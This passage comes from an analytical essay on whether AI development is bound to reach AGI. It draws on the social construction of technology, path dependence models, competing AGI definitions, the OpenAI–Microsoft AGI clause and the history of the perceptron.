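On this account, saying that the safety bicycle won because it was better explains very little. The men who bought penny-farthings had a different idea of what made a bicycle good, and the standard by which the safety bicycle is superior became common only as the safety bicycle did. Lawson's bicyclette was not successful, as UMSL's lecture notes *The Social Construction* point out, even though it looks in hindsight like the obvious next step after the penny-farthing. A historian who explains the design's later success by its merits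 must also explain why those merits did not persuade people the first time.

The bicycle case shows that nobody was working toward a design they already had in mind. It is weaker evidence that people could have ended up with something quite different. A chain let one machine satisfy people who wanted speed and people who wanted safety, which may be why most groups settled on that design. The races also tested how well the tires performed, regardless of what anyone thought of them.

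Bijker later wrote that machines "work" because the relevant groups have accepted them. In *Introductory essay*, which opens a collection on the social shaping of technology, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) object that this plays down the material world, and their examples include suspension bridges that collapsed. But they agree that historians should explain why a machine works rather than take it for granted.

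The success of large language models likewise doesn't show that they were bound to beat other approaches to AI, because companies have put far more effort into improving them than into most of the alternatives. It also doesn't show that the alternatives would have done as well with the same effort.

### Natural trajectories

Economists have another account of why technologies seem to move in one direction. In 1977, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote of "natural trajectories", and in 1982 Giovanni Dosi developed the related idea of a technological trajectory. Engineers in a field share an example of a good solution and keep improving it in the same ways, such as making it faster or smaller. Because they work on the same problems with similar methods, progress can be steady and fairly predictable for years.

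MacKenzie, a sociologist, found many of these economists' ideas helpful but argued that they were wrong to think of trajectories as natural. He and Wajcman explain in their essay that this is because people can develop a shared example in more than one way. After the Second World War, American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 missile. The Americans had real V-2s and most of the German design team, and the Soviets built careful replicas with help from some of the designers. The two countries then developed significantly different missiles.

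MacKenzie and Wajcman also describe the historian Thomas Hughes's study of the German chemical company I. G. Farben. Its chemists learned to combine substances with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, and they used the method to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, and finally gasoline from coal. The third step did not follow automatically from the first two, since the American company Du Pont took those two and not the third. The German state wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime, while Du Pont worked in a very different environment.

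This comparison counts against the inner-logic version of the claim, since two companies with similar knowledge reached different outcomes. It counts less against the incentive version, since a state that feared for its supplies strongly wanted synthetic gasoline and got it.

Hughes also studied how engineers decide what to work on. He borrowed a military term, the reverse salient, for a part of a system that has fallen behind the rest. For example, when engineers raised the voltage of power lines to carry electricity farther, they lost power between the lines, so they concentrated on that problem. Hughes thought that most inventions probably come from such efforts. But a part lags only in relation to a goal. A language model that forgets what it learned last week has a serious gap in the eyes of someone who wants AGI, but the gap may not matter at all to a company that sells translations.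 When researchers list what AI systems still lack, they have usually already taken AGI as the field's goal, which makes progress toward it look more automatic than it is.

### Missile accuracy

MacKenzie's fullest case against natural trajectories is *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. American missiles became steadily more accurate from 1945, and many people assumed that this was the natural course of the technology. MacKenzie interviewed the designers of the guidance systems and the officials who chose among them.

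Dietrich Schroeer summarized the findings in the American Physical Society's 1994 reviews of *The Green Fuse* and other books. The US Air Force wanted accurate missiles because it planned to strike military targets. The Navy saw its submarine missiles as weapons against targets such as cities, which require less precision, and it opposed making them more accurate. Engineers could guide a missile in several ways, such as by radio signals, the stars, or inertial instruments that sense the missile's own motion, and they disagreed about how to build nearly every component. Forceful people often settled these disputes. One was Charles Stark Draper, whose MIT laboratory had a highly accurate guidance system ready before the government had chosen to develop the missile that would carry it.

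MacKenzie concluded that the steady improvement in inertial guidance was real but rested on a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Engineers and officials expected accuracy to improve, so they set up laboratories and budgets to improve it, and the results confirmed their expectation. Persuading people and raising money mattered at least as much as the equations.

Schroeer accepted that accuracy was not inevitable but thought that MacKenzie had underestimated the pull of the technology. The more "sweet and beautiful" a technical opportunity is, he wrote, the harder it is to resist. Even the Navy improved its guidance, because it wanted longer-range missiles. An aiming error that puts a missile 200 meters off target at one distance puts it roughly 400 meters off at twice that distance, so the Navy's engineers had to improve guidance just to keep accuracy constant.

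The many methods of guidance support both sides. They show that the route was not fixed, as MacKenzie says, but they also made it less likely that a flaw in one method would stop everyone. Evidence that AI researchers could have used other methods therefore does not show that they could have reached a different result.

### Moore's law

MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* describes Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as by far the most successful example of innovators managing people's expectations. Yet people often treat the doubling as close to a law of nature.

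A company that designs chips has to decide now what it will sell in three years, and the companies that make its manufacturing equipment or write software for its chips have to plan equally far ahead. If all of them expect a doubling by a certain date, each has a strong reason to treat that date as a deadline, since a chip company that falls behind will lose customers and an equipment maker that falls behind will have nothing to sell to the chip company.

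According to MacKenzie and Wajcman, however, the forecast doubling time was originally a year and later became 18 months. Over ten years, the number of components grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years. People have given the same name to these very different rates of progress. The changes show that the trend had no fixed speed, but they don't prove that expectations drove it, because scientists also revise their estimates of natural quantities.

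Shared expectations can't have been enough on their own to sustain Moore's law. Chipmakers could meet their deadlines only because it was physically possible to keep making components smaller. Expecting planes to double in speed every two years would not have made it happen. Moore's law is therefore good evidence that shared expectations can make progress faster and more regular where progress is possible, but it gives little reason to think they can produce progress anywhere.

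### How promises become requirements

Researchers in the sociology of expectations treat forecasts as events in the present and ask who makes them, who believes them and what those people then do. The field shares its name with a 2006 paper by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente. Hudson cites the paper in *Sociology of Expectations* and adds a favorite example of his own, a 1945 article by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The article seems to have predicted the internet partly because it inspired the people who built it.

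In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. A promise usually starts out vague. Someone says that a new technology could do something valuable, and a sponsor pays for a project to find out. The sponsor then wants to see progress, so the project's members turn the promise into a list of things the technology must do. They are no longer free to drop the idea and have to deliver. Repeated rounds may narrow the gap between promise and result, but not always. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a technology look necessary, and that they coordinate many people's expectations.

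For AGI, the process might start with a founder telling investors that a machine able to do most human work is possible and perhaps near. The investors cannot check this, but the payoff would be so large that even a small chance of it might seem worth funding. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), OpenAI and other current leaders got money from technology companies and entrepreneurs who had profited from the dot-com era.

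The founder uses the money to hire researchers, and high salaries draw more people into the field from other work. The company then builds data centers that suit the methods it already uses. Suppose that building and running them costs $2 billion a year, while its present products bring in $500 million. An improved chatbot that earns a little more will no longer cover the difference. The company needs AI that can do much more valuable work, so its engineers now have to deliver what the founder promised. If their next model is clearly better than the last, the company presents it as a step toward AGI and asks investors for a larger sum.

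Whether this cycle grows depends on how much new money each round of results attracts. If every dollar spent brings in $1.50 for the next round, $1 billion becomes about $58 billion after ten rounds. If it brings in 80 cents, the $1 billion shrinks to about $107 million. Promises can raise that amount for a while, but investors will eventually want to see what the machines can do.

Jedlička recalls Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The comparison with AGI is useful but imperfect. A bank fails when it cannot pay its depositors, so their belief is enough to cause the failure. Belief in AGI can attract money for chips and researchers, but it isn't enough to make the technology work. Expectations therefore strongly influence how and when AI develops, but have less influence on what it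 eventually becomes.

It is also hard to tell how much promises and results each contribute to spending on AI, since both have grown together. The best evidence would come from periods when one changed and the other did not. If investors left after gloomy forecasts although AI systems were still improving, that would suggest spending depends more on expectations, whereas if they stayed through years of such forecasts because the products kept getting better, that would suggest it depends more on results.

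### Path dependence and the urn

A technology can also keep an early lead without anyone making promises about it. The economist Brian Arthur pointed out that many technologies improve as people adopt them. Manufacturers learn by making them, users find faults, and engineers concentrate on the weak points. A technology that gets ahead for any reason, including luck, therefore tends to become better than its neglected rivals. MacKenzie and Wajcman call the result path dependence, because past events continue to influence which technology succeeds.

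Arthur used a model called a Pólya urn, after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same color, and repeats this many times. Each color stands for a technology, and each draw stands for a new user, who is more likely to choose whichever technology is already more common.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After two draws, the chance of having drawn two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same pattern holds for any number of draws. The probability of a particular sequence with k reds in n draws is

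k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

whatever order the colors come in. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two gives

P(k reds in n draws) = 1 / (n + 1)

Every possible number of red balls is therefore equally likely. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and it is as likely to contain 7 red balls as 50 or 93. If the drawing continues, the share of red balls stabilizes, since one more ball hardly changes the share in an urn that already holds thousands. But it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and nothing about the balls makes one value more likely than another.

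Early draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up with a majority. If the first ten are all red, the chance is about 99.95%. When a popular technology's chance of being chosen next rises faster than its share, one technology eventually takes over almost completely, and which one still depends on the early choices.

By contrast, some processes have only one stable outcome. Suppose each ball added to the urn has an 80% chance of being red and a 20% chance of being blue, regardless of what the urn already contains. The share of red balls then always approaches 80%, whatever colors come first. Technology would develop this way if users judged each product on fixed merits and ignored its popularity.

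Someone who saw only one urn could not tell which process had filled it. The second process always ends at 80% red, but a Pólya urn may do so by chance. Studying the order of the draws would not help, because in both processes a sequence's probability depends only on how many reds it contains. Mathematicians have proved that a single long run from a Pólya urn looks exactly like a series of tosses of a biased coin. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer inevitability or contingency from a single history.

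AI also has only one history, which makes it hard to tell why companies now put most of their effort into large neural networks. These networks may be the best method, or they may have gained an early lead and improved with use. If groups of researchers who had not read one another's papers or used the same chips kept arriving at the same method, that would suggest a single stable outcome. But AI researchers around the world learn from one another, so their choices of method are not independent.

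A disturbance could be more informative. Suppose 50 blue balls are added to an urn that holds 80 red and 20 blue, so the share of red falls to about 53%. In the process with one stable outcome, the share will climb back toward 80%. In the Pólya urn, it may rise or fall, but it has no tendency to return. The equivalent in AI would be a government funding a neglected method heavily for ten years and then stopping. If the method kept its new share of researchers, its earlier neglect would look like an accident. If researchers went back to neural networks, that would be some evidence that neural networks are better, although their existing chips and skills might also draw them back.

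### Disputed cases of lock-in

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers arranged the letters to stop the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming. Electronic keyboards do not jam, but almost nobody switches to another layout. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Britain settled its "gauge war" with an act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard.

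The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed many such cases. They argue that people are unlikely to stay with a clearly worse technology forever, because a manufacturer can sell the better one below cost until it catches on, or a government can subsidize it. They also point out that the evidence that other keyboards are better than QWERTY is ambiguous at best. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept much of this and think Arthur may have exaggerated how often people get stuck with a plainly inferior technology. But they reply that people usually don't know which technology would be better after years of further work. The safest course is then to improve what they already have, which makes history matter more.

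This reply applies well to AI. Nobody knows how well a neglected method would work if companies spent as much on it as they have on language models, so a cautious company will keep improving language models.

The railway example also shows that path dependence may have little effect on which technologies people end up with. With a different act of Parliament, Britain would have had wider or narrower tracks, but it would still have had railways. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, argues that the number of possible technologies is probably enormous and that people explore them haphazardly, which favors strong path dependence. But he adds that this may not matter if only a small fraction of them is useful, because people who start with different technologies may end up with the same useful ones. If AGI is among the useful ones, many different histories could lead to it.

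### Criticism of the constructivists

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked social constructivism in a 1993 essay, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He complained that constructivists explain where technologies come from but neglect their consequences and avoid taking a moral position. He also thought they study the groups that took part in a decision but overlook people who had no say and options nobody considered. He accused them of concentrating on the participants' immediate interests and ignoring deeper cultural and economic causes.

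The last complaint matters most for the question of inevitability. A researcher who studies one design dispute will usually find that it could have gone either way. But if the same investors and defense ministries influence thousands of such disputes, the overall direction may still be fairly predictable. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later discussion of the theory, tries to address the complaint by adding ideas about structure from organizational sociology and political economy. These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to use as an argument that any outcome was possible.

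MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves write that companies in a competitive market cannot stand still, so competition makes technical change inevitable and strongly influences its direction. They mean this as a criticism of determinism, since markets are part of society. But their point is close to Dafoe's argument about competition between societies, and someone who believes the incentive version of the claim could accept all of it. The STS case is much stronger against the idea that technology has an inner logic than against the idea that rivals drive one another toward AGI.

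Sally Wyatt, an STS scholar, has asked why determinism survives outside universities when her colleagues consider it refuted. One reason is that it is useful. For example, a manager who says that technology requires layoffs does not have to defend them as a choice. Wyatt therefore wants researchers to study determinism as a belief that people act on, rather than simply dismiss it as a mistake.

Critics of the AI industry can also be technological determinists. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses an October 2025 video lecture in which US senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Sanders began with the view that a fairly small number of technologists had unleashed AI on the world and that nobody was in charge of it.

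Even if STS scholars are right that expectations created the path to AGI, that path may still be hard to leave. In a bank run, a depositor who knows the rumor is false still has good reason to withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to. Similarly, a company that doubts AGI is near may join the race because its investors and rivals believe it is, so explaining to companies that the race depends on shared beliefs will not end it.

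But the explanation affects what might work. Governments can stop a run on a sound bank by guaranteeing deposits, because each customer then has less reason to fear that others will withdraw their money. A guarantee does not make a bank sound if it has already lost its money. An agreement that companies and governments could verify might stop the race to AGI if the race is like a run on a sound bank, but it would have much less effect if the technology nearly builds itself.

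### Forecasts that provoke resistance

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, explores this possibility in his August 2026 paper by examining two accounts of how AI might gradually lead to disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could accumulate until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests.

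Jedlička considers both accounts largely determinist, even though they discuss society at length. In his reading, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it, and they portray people as passive while their power disappears. He lists several social mechanisms that could change the outcome:

- People act on their interpretation of AI, which may become self-fulfilling.
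- Those who lose from AI organize against it, and those who depend on it organize in its defense.
- Early technical and legal decisions become hard to reverse.
- The United States, China and the European Union adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.
- Some people grow attached to AI companions, while others feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it.

He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the expected arrival of superhuman AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before anyone builds such a machine, and it might prevent anyone from doing so. The reaction could also fail to prevent this, or lead to a crackdown that strengthens existing powers.

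The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Jedlička himself acknowledges that both accounts discuss ways to govern AI, and that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. That assumption may be wrong, but it is a reason to expect little effective resistance, and it concerns power rather than technology's inner logic.

His historical examples also show that people often resist new machines, but not that they usually succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting direct effect, and he concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He offers his mechanisms to widen the range of futures people consider, and does not specify when one mechanism would outweigh the others. A forecaster who took the mechanisms seriously would have good reason to be less confident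 about AGI's arrival, but would not know whether to expect it sooner, later or never.

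## Whether general intelligence is a single destination

Forecasting whether and when AGI will arrive requires knowing what would count as its arrival. For some technologies this is easy. The scientists of the Manhattan Project wanted a nuclear explosion, and everyone at the test site in July 1945 could tell that they had succeeded. If AGI has no comparable test, two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The claim that AI is bound for AGI then covers several different claims, which may come true decades apart or, in some cases, never.

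### What the definitions disagree about

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices their writers made. It starts from the idea that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling someone intelligent both describes what she does and praises it. Anyone who defines such a word must decide what deserves praise, and data alone cannot settle that.

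They found nine points on which definitions differ. One is whether to measure general intelligence by economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives little weight to unpaid work. Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another is whether the machine needs a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that it should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to measure than mental ones.

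Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require a machine to think as people do, or to be conscious, while others consider only what it can do. Most tests examine one system working alone, but Nick Bostrom compares machines with the combined ability of companies, countries or all humanity. Writers also disagree about which abilities matter most. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Others consider reliable logic and arithmetic essential.

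Of the choices in defining intelligence, how to treat goals would change the machines most. Many researchers define intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals one has. By that definition, Bostrom's hypothetical machine that is brilliant at filling the world with paperclips is intelligent. If intelligence also includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, that machine lacks an important part of it, and so does an assistant that can never question its instructions. Companies would have to build different systems depending on whether they wanted obedience or the ability to object.

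Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors draw on feminist philosophy and STS. They cite Attard-Frost's view that intelligence is a performance that depends on the surroundings, other people and whoever is measuring it. They also use the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of democracy as a kind of social intelligence. One of her examples is Bina Agarwal's research on village groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had work to do at home. Excluding women made the groups less fair and less effective. A more intelligent chairman would not have solved this problem, because the people with the relevant knowledge were absent. *Unsocial Intelligence* concludes that the people AI will affect should help decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

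However, a word can reflect values and still refer to something real. A patient who recovers from pneumonia is healthier on any sensible definition of health. The taxonomy is a stronger objection to the idea of a single destination where the choices would lead engineers to build different systems, as with the coffee-making robot and a program without a body.

### Two definitions and one system

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors tried to settle what AGI means in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten areas, using a theory psychologists developed from decades of human test results, and gave each area 10% of the total score. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning,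 vision, speed and the ability to store long-term memories. They gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

A machine could meet either this definition or OpenAI's without meeting the other. Suppose a machine gets full marks in nine areas but cannot form lasting memories. It scores 90%, so it is not AGI by Hendrycks's definition, but if a company gave it a file of notes to consult, it might outperform people at most paid work. Now suppose a machine matches a well-educated adult in all ten areas and so scores 100%. It could still fall well short of OpenAI's definition, because few well-educated adults can land an airliner or remove an appendix, and the machine might have no hands.

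Each definition also depends on how things are counted. If storing memories were worth 28% and the other areas 8% each, the forgetful machine would score 72%. In the charter, "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Machines that outperformed people in jobs making up 40% of hours and 60% of wages would pass if it meant wages but fail if it meant hours. The charter also uses the plural "systems", so thousands of specialized programs could arguably satisfy it together, even if none of them were general.

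These differences became a public dispute on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) points out that he had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *AI is now superior to humans* (Goldstuck) reports that Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI but said he thought it did, while OpenAI's launch page made no such claim.

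Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that a few days earlier Sam Altman had called AGI a very poorly defined term and, at best, an irrelevant marketing one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented Astra as a milestone on the way to "personal AGI", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI's newest model is all techies want* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most such models run on, announced that AGI had arrived but gave no definition, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted. It also reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied that such declarations muddy the debate and that Astra falls short of the usual definitions, despite its gains in areas such as programming.

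It is unclear whether Astra meets the charter's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes a model that can research a topic, build a website and fix software largely on its own, which fits the charter's demand for autonomy. But Astra scored only 59.3% on one set of realistic office tasks. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Although the omission does not prove that Astra did badly, GDPval is OpenAI's closest test of the charter's definition.

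Astra's success with research-level mathematics and its skill at breaking into software both count as valuable work under the charter. Under Hendrycks's definition, the mathematics could add at most ten points, because mathematics is one area in ten, and the hacking would hardly count. The result might depend on whether Astra can form lasting memories. Astra would need a robot to attempt Wozniak's test, but it already meets Brockman's personal standard. People who agree on what Astra can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

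### The AGI clause

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the same question. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their contract came to include an "AGI clause". Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI as its charter defines it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that, at first, only OpenAI's board could declare that this had happened.

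Tech Trenches also cites a report that the companies' 2023 contract set another test for AGI, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit depends on prices, customers and competitors as well as on the system itself, so a system that counts as AGI in a boom might not qualify in a recession.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032. Microsoft's share of revenue was 20%, so if OpenAI had earned $50 billion in a year, the panel's interpretation of a one-sentence definition of AGI could have decided which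 company kept $10 billion.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they dropped the AGI clause. Under the terms published on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describes the license as valid however far the technology advances. Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing in September that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract.

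The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argue that people take a measure more for granted once organizations have arranged work and money around it. *Unsocial Intelligence* applies their argument to AGI and compares AGI to university rankings, which begin to change what universities do once universities compete for places in them. The AGI clause had a similar effect. It attached a verification procedure and a price to a phrase from a mission statement, so investors and lawyers had to treat AGI as an event with a date, whether or not it was one.

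The end of the clause shows that companies can also remove a definition from their institutions when it becomes inconvenient. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the press that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty. This is good evidence that neither company wanted its income to depend on the date of AGI, but much weaker evidence that AGI is not a real destination. OpenAI had another motive in the deal, which was to sell through other cloud providers. Sensible people also avoid contracts that depend on an event that is hard to date, even when it is sure to happen.

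### A single scale

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of intelligence as a line with mice near one end, people further along and machines moving past them. People who expect AI to reach human level and then superintelligence often picture it this way. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were powerful but took decades to change the economy because people had to reorganize their work around them.

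Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not a single quantity and that people should worry about power instead, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools. On this view, comparing a machine with an unaided person is misleading, because people will be using machines too.

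A small example shows why a single scale causes trouble. Suppose system A scores 90 at coding and 20 at remembering what it learns, while system B scores 60 at both. If the two abilities count equally, B leads by 60 to 55. If coding counts for 70%, A leads by 69 to 60. More generally, if w is the weight given to coding, A is ahead when

90w + 20(1 − w) > 60

which is true when w is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. A software company and a school could rank the two systems in opposite orders, and both would be right about their own needs. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights, however. A system that scores 70 at both abilities is better than B whatever anyone thinks of coding.

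Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that reaching "human level" would have any fixed consequence. Their comparison between machines and people who use machines is weaker. Like Drago's case for tools that assist human workers, it loses force if machines come to work better alone than with people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to become the supervision of AI, partly because laws and customers will demand it. That may happen, but it depends much more on how well those demands hold up against competition than on the nature of intelligence.

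### Many goals instead of one

If AGI is several aims under one name, researchers might do better to choose among them openly. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue for this and describe six "traps" that they believe talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: a shared word gives the impression that people want the same thing. By contrast, researchers who work on fairness now widely accept that its mathematical definitions conflict.
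- Supercharging bad science: vague goals produce claims that nobody can refute. For example, researchers have described a model that links objects to their visual context as having "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a social or ethical choice as a purely technical one.
- Goal lottery: luck or incentives, rather than merit, decide what people pursue. Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige, even when the scores say little about real use.
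- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. It is then hard to test, because nobody has said under what conditions it should work.
- Normalized exclusion: a few people set goals for everyone. Other disciplines and affected communities have little say, and few universities can afford the computing power that large companies use.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and let more people help choose the goals. For example, a team might aim to detect a certain cancer on scans at least as reliably as two radiologists, and it would be clear if the team failed.

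The paper makes a stronger case that the traps exist than that the goal of AGI causes them. Researchers pursued benchmark scores and ignored other disciplines long before most of them talked about AGI, and they might continue if the term disappeared. Blili-Hamelin and Graziul's group also concede that a careful definition could avoid some of the traps. If the field insists on one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what that means at least as much as they disagree about AGI, although there are established ways to check whether a particular tool helps its users.

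In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued that intelligence is social, but that the dominant vision of AI treats it as something a machine has by itself. In their view, this vision leads researchers to measure success by how well machines replace people, and it concentrates power among engineers. They wanted funders to instead support technologies that help people think and work together, citing personal computers, the internet, Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with online public consultation as examples.

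These examples show that people can build very successful technology without trying to imitate or replace a person, but not that such technology would attract the money now going to autonomous systems. OpenAI has since moved further in the direction Siddarth and her co-authors criticized, and promotes Astra as a model that completes work without someone directing each step.

People with different goals may still end up using the same kind of machine. A hospital, a law firm and a translation agency may all buy the same general model if it is cheaper than specialized models and does their work well enough. Companies could then build general AI to serve these separate purposes, even if it was not a shared goal.

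### Direction without a definite end

Defenders of the claim that AI is heading for AGI can reply that a destination need not have a sharp boundary. Men go bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Likewise, AI systems might clearly become general even if nobody could say exactly when it happened.

This answers the objection that AGI has no sharp boundary. It does not fully answer *Unsocial Intelligence*, because people who disagree about baldness are all counting hair, while people who disagree about AGI may be measuring different things, such as wages, test scores or signs of consciousness. The argument about weights still gives the defender some help. According to Goldstuck and Business Standard, Astra beat its predecessor on OpenAI's published tests of computer use, office tasks and automated workflows, so it comes out ahead however one weighs those three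 results. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and steady gains do not show how far they will continue, but they do indicate a direction.

Another reply is that one machine could eventually satisfy several definitions. A system that could do everything people can do, with a body where the task needs one, would meet the charter's definition and Hendrycks's, and would pass the coffee test. If AI met these three standards in different years, say 2030, 2034 and 2045, the dispute over definitions would have been about timing. For this reason, Ilya Sutskever's prediction that AI will one day do everything people can do avoids many of the arguments about AGI.

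But this reply works only for definitions based on results. A machine could do everything and still not be conscious or think as people do. And no single system could both obey every instruction and refuse those it judged worthless. Developers may also stop before meeting every definition. If specialized machines already do most of the profitable work, a company may have little reason to pay for the last few abilities that would make a single machine general.

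The strongest answer to the definitional objection is that the name hardly matters. Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to spread concern about superintelligence, denies that a machine needs general intelligence to match or outperform people. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) judges that Astra has not been shown to be AGI, but thinks a system that can do students' assignments undermines much of what schools assume, whatever people call it. OpenAI restricts access to some of Astra's abilities because the model can find unknown security flaws and write working attacks against well-defended systems. The company defines its threshold for that danger by what the model can do, so nobody has to decide whether it is AGI.

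This reply effectively accepts the advice to be specific. If the danger is automated hacking, people can measure hacking, and if it is unemployment, they can study jobs and wages. Being specific weakens some of the four versions of the inevitability claim more than others. Kurzweil's purpose version needs a destination, since history cannot aim at something that nobody can identify. The inner-logic version also requires an account of where the fixed path leads. But someone who believes the incentive version can drop the word AGI and say that competition will push companies to build machines that do more paid work with less supervision. That claim is clear enough to test, and it could be true whether the result is one general machine or many narrow ones.

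## What the history of AI research shows

The STS case against fixed technical paths draws mostly on the histories of bicycles, missiles and keyboards. In AI, researchers have abandoned entire approaches and sometimes returned to them decades later. Several studies examine why, and their evidence is mainly about which methods people used and when.

### The perceptron controversy

In the late 1950s, researchers had two main ideas about how to build an intelligent machine. Symbolic AI researchers wanted to write knowledge down as symbols and rules that a computer could apply. Others wanted to build neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to each other and training adjusts the strength of each connection. The most famous neural network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell. Most AI researchers had dismissed neural networks by 1970, but thousands of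 people were working on them by the late 1980s.

The usual explanation for the dismissal is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. They proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain simple tasks. One such task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The perceptron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the task requires that:

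- t ≥ 0, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are off
- a > t and b > t, because either input alone must be enough
- a + b ≤ t, because the output must be 0 when both are on

But if a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. So no choice of weights can meet all the conditions.

A network with another layer of units in the middle can do the task easily, but nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train one. Researchers could see how wrong the output was but not how much each middle unit had contributed to the error. Minsky and Papert made an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron would lead nowhere, but they had no proof that larger networks were useless.

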